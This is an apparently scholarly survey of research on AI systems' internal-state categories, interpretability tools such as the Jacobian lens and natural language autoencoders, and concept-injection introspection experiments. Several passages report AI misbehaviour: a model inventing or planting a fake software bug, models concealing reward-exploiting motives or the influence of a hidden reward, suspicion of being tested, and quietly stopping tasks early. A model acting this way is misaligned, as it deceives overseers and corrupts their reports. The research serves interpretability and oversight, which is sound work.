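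Systems can use different signals for the same categories. The pigeons that reported their drug states would have done just as well if the experimenters had swapped the letters for "stimulant" and "depressant" from the start. Two flocks trained with opposite letters would have misunderstood each other but sorted their states in the same way. In other cases, the categories themselves differ. If one Hanabi team uses a hint for any card that is safe to play and another uses it only for the leftmost card, the hints cover different situations, and swapping labels won't make them match. To find out which kind of difference arises for internal states, researchers could pair a sender from one of Wu and Xiao's runs with a receiver from another and check whether relabelling the seven tokens restores their score.

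### Jargon in long training runs

Language models start out with a shared vocabulary, but a model can drift away from it during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. In a few reinforcement-learning environments, when the model worked on a problem for a long time, its reasoning filled up with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. It usually returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or answering a person. The worst case was a card puzzle where, near the end of training, most of the model's long attempts began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible.

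A patient reader can work out much of the sample that Anthropic published. The puzzle looks like a form of solitaire with eight columns, called t1 to t8, and a few spare cells that hold one card each. To "cell" a card apparently means to move it to a spare cell, and to "dig" a column means to move cards off it to reach one underneath. Arrows show where cards go, and three cards followed by "FULL" means that no cell is left. This is compressed ordinary language, much like chess notation. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, a blog post on the sample, also leans towards this view, partly because the model returns to intelligible language when it presents its findings. That is weaker evidence than the sample itself, since a model could reach its conclusions with concepts that have no English name and then state them in plain English.

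One or two terms do look like concepts the model made for the puzzle. It gives a card a "window", which seems to be the period when the card has to occupy a cell, and then looks for overlaps between windows to find when it will need too many cells at once. Someone who plans hospital beds would recognise the idea. If the concept is new, it is new in the way that AlphaZero's concepts were new to grandmasters, though it is much easier to explain than those were.

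Nearly all the terms are about cards and moves, but the skull emojis are possible exceptions. They tend to appear where a line of play runs out of cells, and the extract ends in a long scream. A skull might mean only that the board has no legal move left, or it might mean "this plan is failing", which would be a category for the model's own planning. Nobody has yet looked for that kind of category in the Sokoban agent. We can't tell from the text which interpretation is right, because skulls would appear in the same places under both. People use skulls and screams this way online, so even if the category is about the model itself, the model probably didn't invent this way of expressing it.

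The clearest candidates for self-state categories appear elsewhere in Anthropic's system card. Readings of the model's activations suggested that it sometimes stopped a task early because of "fatigue" or a limited token budget, without mentioning either. Those are the researchers' words and have no connection with the jargon. The system card also covers only one model, so it can't show whether a second training run would have produced the same shorthand.

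### Which findings concern a system's own states?

Most of this research compares how networks represent words, pictures or cards. A few studies come closer to self-state categories.

Some of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in all five versions of GPT-2 change how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports similar neurons in several other model families, though with weaker effects in Pythia and Gemma. These neurons mostly alter the model's confidence without favouring any particular word. When researchers suppressed the strongest one in LLaMA2 7B, the model became more confident, which improved its score where it was right and worsened it where it was wrong, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. This role recurs across seeds and model designs, although a neuron can adjust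 confidence without the model representing how confident it is.

Extension seems to vary more. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, each trained on one set of questions and tested on others. In Llama, the probes beat a simple guess by 18.9 percentage points on questions like those in training and by 15.2 on new sets, so they kept about 81% of their advantage. In Gemma and Qwen, they did worse than the simple guess on new sets, on average. Llama may have one general category for "probably right", while the other two may have categories tied to the subject of the question. The paper notes that Llama 3's published training included a stage devoted to factual accuracy and refusals, which the reports on the other two don't describe. This difference in training may explain the difference in extension,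 but the models also differ in design and data.

The probes could be the problem instead. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on one set of questions scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe trained on the second set scored 0.99, using an almost unrelated direction. Training a single probe on several sets at once greatly improved its performance on unfamiliar sets, by 42 and 33 points on two of them for Mistral-7B. This suggests that a general category was available but the first probe failed to detect it.

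Emotion concepts can play similar roles in models that encode them differently. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that directions for emotions in two open models correlated with human ratings of pleasantness, at 0.83 and 0.76. One model encoded pleasantness in its early layers, and the other built it up gradually through its late layers. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) translated emotion directions from one model's activations into another's, and the translated directions still had their effects when used for steering. Both studies concern emotion concepts in general, which a model needs to write about people, so they don't show that the models apply these concepts to themselves.

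| Finding | What it bears on | Tested on a self-state category? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units leaves behaviour unchanged | Encoding | Holds for any category |
| Models agree broadly on which items belong together | Extension | No |
| Models agree much less on exact distances | Encoding | No |
| Models represent inputs alike but process them differently | Role | No |
| Few single neurons match across seeds | Encoding | No |
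| Neurons that adjust confidence recur across seeds | Role | Partly |
| Autoencoders find different features in one model | Encoding, as the tool divides it | No |
| Traits pass through numbers mainly between copies | Encoding | No |
| Hanabi partners from separate runs misread hints | Extension and role of signals | No |
| Jargon appears in long training runs | Extension and role of words | Unclear |
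| Correctness probes carry over to new questions in some models only | Extension | Yes, for "probably right" |
| Translated emotion directions keep their effects | Role | Only for emotions in general |

A few results come close to self-state categories, but only the one for GPT-2's confidence neurons comes from models that differ only in their random seed. The correctness and emotion studies compare finished models with different designs, data and rewards, so any of these could have caused a difference between the models. Researchers could start with the fifty Pythia runs, which would take little compute. They could reward each model in the same way for declining questions it is likely to get wrong, then compare which questions each one declines.

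## Can instruments read a system's states from outside?

Two of those runs might decline the same questions for different reasons. A researcher could use a probe to check for a particular reason, but only after thinking of it. Several newer instruments put a model's activations into words without anyone choosing a category first, so they might reveal categories that nobody expected.

### The Jacobian lens

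The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that it disposes the model to say, either next or later on. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic and tested it on several Claude models. At each token, every layer of a language model passes its activations to the next layer, and the final layer's determine which token the model is likely to produce. Building and using the lens takes four steps:

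1. The researchers run the model on a thousand passages. For each number at a given layer, they calculate how a tiny change would alter the final layer's numbers, at the same token and at later ones. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. They average these tables over all the passages and positions, which leaves one table for each layer.
3. To read a new activation, they multiply it by that layer's table. This estimates what the activation would contribute to the final layer in a typical context.
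4. They convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model itself does when it chooses a word, and list the highest scores.

In symbols:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's activation at the same or a later position t′. The symbol ∂ stands for a very small change, so the fraction is the change in the final layer per unit of change at layer ℓ. Norm rescales the result, W_U is the model's table for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

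The averaging matters most. Suppose that raising one number in the activation by one unit raises the score for "lemon" by 3 in a recipe and by 1 in a story about a painter. The same change raises the score for "Tuesday" by 4 in one diary entry and lowers it by 4 in another. The average effects are 2 for "lemon" and 0 for "Tuesday", so the lens links this number to "lemon" and omits its link to "Tuesday", which depended on the passage.

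The lens gives every token its own direction in the activations at each layer, so researchers can use it both to read a state and to change it by swapping one word's direction for another's.

### States the model can report and reason with

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. After they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The model could also hold something in mind while doing something else. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence and the lens listed "orange". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in its middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

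The model also uses these directions in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the animal as a spider without writing the word. "Spider" appeared in the lens, and swapping its direction for that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

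About 25 of these word directions are active at a time, and together they explain no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that a few word directions can reproduce its J-space component. When the researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into this component and the remainder, the J-space component typically held only 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

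The researchers compare this arrangement to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which information becomes available to consciousness when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Their main result for self-state categories is that a model can use a state in many ways at once, whereas the simple agent used "unsure" only to defer.

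To test what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. The model could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. It also did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

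Under milder suppression, the model still wrote fluently when asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, but its language became more detached and mechanical. Its description of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, so the result is weak evidence that the model's descriptions of itself come from its own states.

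### The assistant's reactions

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a finished Claude model with an earlier version trained only to predict text. In one conversation, a user mentions taking Tylenol and adds that the pain is gone. Partway through that sentence, the finished model's lens listed "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 mg. The earlier version's lens listed "pain" and "now" for both doses. After training as an assistant, the model had begun to assess the user's situation before the user finished describing it.

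Some of the finished model's reactions concerned its own behaviour. When it played a character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in the lens just before it spoke. The researchers also made it begin an answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, such as cheaper food over better animal welfare. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, although the model went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases.

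The closest thing to a self-state category came from telling the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of the finished model's trials, and the word "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the earlier version. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, so the copied text can't explain the difference.

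These words could mean that the model detected its failure to suppress the concept, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the failure caused them. The instruction also differed between the conditions, so it could have caused the words instead. Because suppression almost never worked, there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. A better test would use an instruction that the model can follow about half the time. If "fail" appeared only when the forbidden concept did, the model would probably be detecting its own failure.

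### Training reports to change reasoning

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses for reports, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They had Haiku 4.5 start ten thousand tasks, stopped each one partway and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. They did not train it on how to continue the task.

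The trained model was tested without being asked to reflect. In one test, it took over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. The model then had to summarise the work so far. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (fully admitting the bug was fake) to 1 (presenting it as real). In another test, a hidden instruction told the model to mislead users, for example by exaggerating their legal risks. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

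After training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens during these tests. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score on the first test rose back to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. Almost all of the improvement therefore depended on those directions. The evidence from the other test is weaker because removing the directions for a similar set of words raised the trained model's score only to 0.23 and also made the untrained model more deceptive.

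This link between report and reasoning complicates the study of self-state categories. A developer who trains a model to say "I'm unsure" in certain situations may also change what the model does in those situations. Its reports could then become accurate because the training altered the state to fit the word. Researchers would need readings from a copy saved before the training to find out what the model's category was like originally.

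### Categories without a word

The lens can name only concepts that have their own entry in the vocabulary. It has no single direction for "prompt injection", a trick in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, so the concept appears as "prompt" and "injection" and a reader has to connect them. The list of words it produces doesn't show how they are related. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to phrases, but it still needs candidate phrases to rank.

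The lens always ranks some token first, so it can produce a misleading word, which may be worse than producing none. Suppose a language model had the exploring robot's category, which is close to "stuck, and a person could fix it". The lens might rank "stuck" and "help" highest, and most readers would assume that the model had the ordinary concept of being stuck. They would then expect it to ask for help even when no person could do anything.

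In one published example, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course. The model may have a category much like panic, or "panic" may be the nearest English word for running out of options late in a task. The list can't show which is true, but researchers could look for other situations that bring up the word and see what the model does when they steer it in the corresponding direction.

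*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also uses the lens to read whole directions by listing the words that fit a direction best and worst. Researchers could do the same with the axis from the maze experiment. A list made up mostly of words for failure would be consistent with the steering results, but it would miss any part of the axis that has no corresponding words.

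The lens can also miss a state that the model is using. Claude can continue a passage with line breaks at the right width, which requires tracking the length of each line. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the lens while Claude did this, and swapping number directions didn't affect where the lines broke. When they asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer. So a self-state category could guide a model's behavior throughout a task without appearing in the lens, as long as the model didn't have to report it or reason with it.

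Adding a word to the vocabulary, as in neologism learning, would help only if the model also learned when to produce the word. The Jacobian lens is even less useful for systems without language. For the exploring robot, it could list only "carry on" and "ask for help", which an observer can already see from the robot's behaviour.

### Models that describe activations

Researchers can avoid the one-word limit by training a second model to describe activations in sentences. Li places these trained explainers between detailed analysis of a model's mechanisms, which is faithful but slow, and asking the model about itself, which is easy but not guaranteed to be faithful.

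| Method | What the describer learns from | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Activations, with questions whose answers are known from the prompt | Correct answers |
| Activation oracles | The same, plus yes-or-no tasks and the text around each activation | Correct answers, including on new kinds of question |
| Natural language autoencoders | Activations alone, after practice on written summaries | How well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description |

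In LatentQA, a prompt might tell a model to include quantum paradoxes in its next reply. The describer receives activations from that conversation and learns to answer questions about how the assistant will behave. *Activation Oracles* (2025) credits this approach to Pan and colleagues and broadens the training so that the describer can answer questions unlike those it has seen. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the describer could still answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and relying on that text, as any reader could.

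A natural language autoencoder needs no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to read. One copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The first copy earns more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, and the second learns from its errors. The score is

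FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average of all activations. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the descriptions reduce it to 0.15, the score is 0.7. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have led researchers to findings they could confirm independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that a describer loses little accuracy on lightly retrained versions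 of the model it was made for.

But the descriptions also contain many false statements, such as quotations that aren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tests whether descriptions reveal how a model solves maths problems without writing out the steps, and concludes "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

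The newest results are mixed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With nearly all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen did better when given an autoencoder's descriptions of a few of Qwen's activations than when given the text. The activations evidently held information that Qwen couldn't report when asked. Scores on every test rose early in the autoencoder's training, but further training lowered some of them, including the score for book periods, even as the reconstructions improved. Training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the activations, and these may not contain what a researcher wants to know.

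Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate with a short final stage in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. That model could check only claims about the text, and nobody has a comparable way to check the claim that a model is "frustrated".

### The reporter that imitates people

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, illustrates the underlying problem with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. They train a reporter to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal states, using cases in which they know the answer. One reporter might translate what those states represent, while another might predict what a person watching the video would conclude. Both would answer every training case correctly. If a thief then took the diamond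 and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the first reporter would answer no and the second would answer yes.

The problem is more serious for self-state categories, because people know the correct label in fewer cases. Suppose they label a model "unsure" whenever its answer sounds hesitant. A reporter could learn to predict how hesitant the answer will sound to a person. It would then give the same description of the agent that reacts to close answers and the agent that reacts to unfamiliar wording, hiding the difference researchers wanted to find.

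A natural language autoencoder's reward doesn't depend on what people think, but its describer still begins by imitating another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the descriptions come out as nonsense. They get the summaries by asking Opus what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage.

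Reconstruction does not necessarily correct those guesses. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does. If a describer wrote "calm" for every state of panic and "panicked" for every state of calm, the second copy would learn the swap and the score would be perfect. In practice, the early summaries probably keep most words close to their usual meanings, but this helps only with states that the summaries described correctly. Even with a good score, the rebuilt activation may not work like the original. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that activations can be close in value to the intended ones without producing the same behaviour.

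*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a model used to describe another model's activations can do well on common tests without any access to those activations, and that its descriptions often reflect its own knowledge. These tests therefore can't show whether a description comes from the activations or from the describing model's own knowledge.

### Telling a translator from an imitator

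Steering is one way to test a description against what the model does. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and used the second copy of the model to turn both versions into activations. They then steered the model with the difference between the two sets of activations. About half the time, it ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

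In another case, the prompt promised a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd numbers much more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that this shows it is a belief. The added vector carries the meaning of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised. This kind of steering is therefore better evidence that words can be turned into activations that affect behaviour than that the original description was right.

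They make a similar point about evidence that a model privately suspects it is being tested. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in real use, and less often when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the evaluations more realistic. A state that registered only that a prompt looked artificial would produce the same pattern. A person would also be more likely to suspect a test when the prompt looked artificial, so an imitator would pass too.

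Predicting new cases is a harder test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and measured which changes to the prompt removed it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the function's inputs were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular changes would affect a behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with the help of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

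None of the three tools improved its predictions. This directly tests for imitation, because a reporter that only works out what a reader would conclude can't help someone who already has the transcript. The tools did affect the predictions, but their useful and misleading hints cancelled out. Their descriptions gave some idea of what was active in the model but almost none of its role. They usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference.

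The result doesn't show that every describer is an imitator. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do if the prompt were different. In other tests, describers have revealed things that a reader could hardly have guessed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the models that grade it, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI investigator with access to the descriptions could discover this motive without seeing the training data. But the describer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its descriptions might have reflected what it had already learned from that training. One control would be to give it activations from an unaltered Haiku and see whether it still mentioned biased graders.

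The most informative cases are those where a system's state is likely to differ from a person's judgement. For example, on the value axis in Qwen3-8B, working code with one-letter variable names scored lower than the same code with normal names. A person who had checked the code would say that the work was going well, and an imitator should produce the same description. A translator's description should indicate that something had changed for the worse, or at least that the code looked unusual. Researchers could then steer Qwen towards the high end of the axis without changing the code. The translator's description should change with the state and predict what Qwen does next, such as writing fewer comments. If the description stayed the same while Qwen's behaviour changed, it would be a description of the code rather than the state.

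## Do a system's reports describe its own states?

Researchers can also ask a language model about its own states directly, without using a second model. Its answers are hard to check, because a model trained on many human self-descriptions can write a convincing one whatever is happening inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by putting a known state into a model and asking the model about it.

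### Concept injection

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, calls the method concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" On some trials, Lindsey added the bread vector to the model's activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

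A trial counted as a success if the model reported a thought before writing the concept's name, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one.

Two controls in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* count against simpler explanations. Injecting the vectors did not make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions with the answer "no", which suggests the vectors did not simply bias it toward "yes". The model also still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it talk about any concept after answering "no", so it did not have to report an injection to mention the injected concept. But the ability was narrow. When the model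 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of its 50 answers looked like introspection.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that, rather than asking about injected thoughts. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When Lindsey added the bread vector to its activations from before the forced word, it more often replied that it had intended the word, and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier state. Similarly, Wu and Xiao's agents compared the echo of a message with a record of the intended message.

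Lindsey sets four criteria for a report that shows introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the report is correct.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a language model because its training taught it to do so is accurate, but the report isn't grounded.
- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that writes three sentences about bread and then concludes that bread is on its mind has only read its own text.
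- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as a state before it reports it. Suppose an injection pushes a model towards the word "love" and it answers "I am thinking about love". It may have begun with the usual words for such an answer and then produced the word it was pushed towards.

Concept injection tests the first three fairly well. Lindsey did not test the fourth directly but argues for it indirectly. Nothing about the concept of bread would lead a model to answer "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, so the model must have registered some fact about its state, perhaps only that it was unusual. The argument has some force, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's imaginary rule, which responds only to the overall size of the activations, would also produce a "yes" without representing anything as a thought.

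### Detecting a change without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 31.7%. Neither reported one in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials and Llama in at most 12.9%.

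The models' mistakes suggest why. If a model detected an injection by recognising the injected concept, we would expect near misses, such as "butter" for "bread". But 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer, and neither model's wrong answers had much to do with the concept that Lederman and Mahowald had injected.

Correct names probably came from the vector's continued influence on the answer, as in the "love" example. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answer, and correct ones as late as 43 words in. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen still detected it about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the later half of the network.

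Injection also made Qwen agree with odd claims. At one setting, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At some layers, however, it reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these claims. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can introspect, but by a mechanism that detects only that something is unusual.

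Singh and colleagues question what a correct "yes" shows in Lindsey's experiment. The model's state is strange only in the trials in which somebody has altered its activations, so the model could be responding to either fact. They added a third kind of trial, with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these trials as injections. When the models could also answer that they had been manipulated through the text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B failed in the same way, although it had largely reproduced Lindsey's result in the simpler test.

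This is good evidence that the models have no specific category for "someone altered my activations". It is weaker evidence against a broader category such as "my state is unusual", because a prompt that demands an obsession with bread presumably puts a model in an unusual state. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might register a state without registering where it came from. But the design doesn't rule out that the models are responding only to an odd conversation. The researchers also couldn't test Claude, because its activations are not available outside Anthropic.

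Models that take images as well as text make a related mistake. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that such models frequently describe an injected concept as something visible in the picture. Replacing the model's activations for the picture with those for a plain grey image restored correct reports if the replacement began early enough in the network. The models evidently had information about the concept but attributed it to the input.

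### Labels that the input gives away

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, models learned to label their own activations as high or low along a chosen direction, but they may have relied on the wording of the sentences. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on only the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. For directions that follow the largest natural variation in the activations, the classifiers did at least as well as the model. The researchers then built directions from randomly shuffled labels, so the directions matched no meaning in the sentences. On these directions, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

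*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* reports much the same result. The model read a text that might claim, for example, that Rome is the capital of France. It then had to judge, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favoured the answer it had learned, Paris. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only the two names, "France" and "Rome" in this example, were right 50% and 57% of the time.

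That study also changed the activations while keeping the text the same, which shows that the altered state affects the answer. Singh and colleagues reply that the model could still be working out its answer from the names, using representations of them that the injection has distorted. An intervention therefore shows that a state affects a report, but not whether the report is about that state.

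### What a gap between probe and report means

A model may fail to report a state because it has no information about the state, or because it has the information but its answer doesn't depend on it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, separated these cases using copies of OLMo 3 32B from different stages of its training. The model read nine numbered sentences while the researchers added a vector to its activations for one of them. It then had to give the number of that sentence, which it would get right 11.1% of the time by chance. On the same trials, the researchers used a probe to predict the number from the model's activations just before it answered.

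| Copy of OLMo 3 32B | Layer of the injection | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The early copy carried almost complete information about which sentence the researchers had altered, but its answers did not use that information. The probe learned from 288 trials labelled with the altered sentence, whereas the model had only the question. The gap shows that an outsider can extract the information and that the model has not yet learned to connect it with this question. It does not necessarily mean that the model noticed the change but could not report it.

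A probe's success is also very weak evidence of a category. Even before training, when the network's weights were random, a probe with the same settings was right 37.2% of the time. In other random networks, Rubin and colleagues could still identify the altered sentence more often than chance after 256 further tokens of unrelated text. These networks are designed to pass information from each position to later ones, so a large disturbance leaves a trace even if the network hasn't learned to use it. This makes the model's success by the end of training less impressive, because it was reporting something easy to detect, which doesn't imply that it could report how it solves a problem. The last row of the table also shows that failure in one setting doesn't establish a general inability.

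In other cases, the model does seem to connect the information with the question, but a later step overrides the result. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its answers normally denied that anything had happened. But when they used a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens to convert its intermediate activations into words, they found clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect made it much more sensitive to injections. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in trials where their models answered "no". In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

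A state may also guide behaviour without being reported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* describes an injected "pain" state that changed what models did and that a probe could read where the answer formed. The models did not name the state until researchers trained them to. Even when asked while it was present, untrained models reported it no more often than in matched controls, with one exception of 2.2 percentage points. Anyone relying on self-reports would have concluded that there was no such state.

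### How a model detects an injection

The dispute over anomaly detection concerns what happens between the injection and the answer. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B by breaking down its activity into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Some features, which they call gates, are active under ordinary conditions and push the model's answer towards "no". Hundreds of thousands of others, called evidence carriers, each respond to a different sort of disturbance. For instance, one responds to geological terms and becomes active when the researchers inject "granite". Together, the evidence carriers reduce the gates' activity, allowing the model to answer "yes".

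When the researchers reset the main gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model named the concept when made to guess fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting and naming therefore rely on largely separate processes, as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from behaviour. Copying the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection made the model falsely report one up to 25.1% of the time.

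Macar and colleagues also tested whether some vectors lead to detection only because they push the model towards answering "yes". If so, a vector and its opposite could not both lead to detection. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model readily detected and injected the difference between the two concepts in each direction. Both directions led to detection in 23.3% of pairs, so the model responds to departures from normal in many directions, and a bias towards "yes" can't be the whole explanation.

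This ability appeared late in training. The version of Gemma trained only to predict text reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Copies of OLMo 3.1 32B failed in the same way, even after training on example answers. They began to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The subject of those pairs hardly mattered, since each type the researchers tried produced at least a small effect by itself. Berg and Kaiser's directions for good and bad gained most of their influence at the same stage.

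Rubin and colleagues found that a base model could locate altered sentences without any such training, but their task was different. Their model had to choose one of nine sentences, so it could pick the oddest. A model that must say whether anything happened also needs a boundary between normal and odd. Training on preferred and rejected answers seems to give the model a default answer of "no" and a way to make exceptions.

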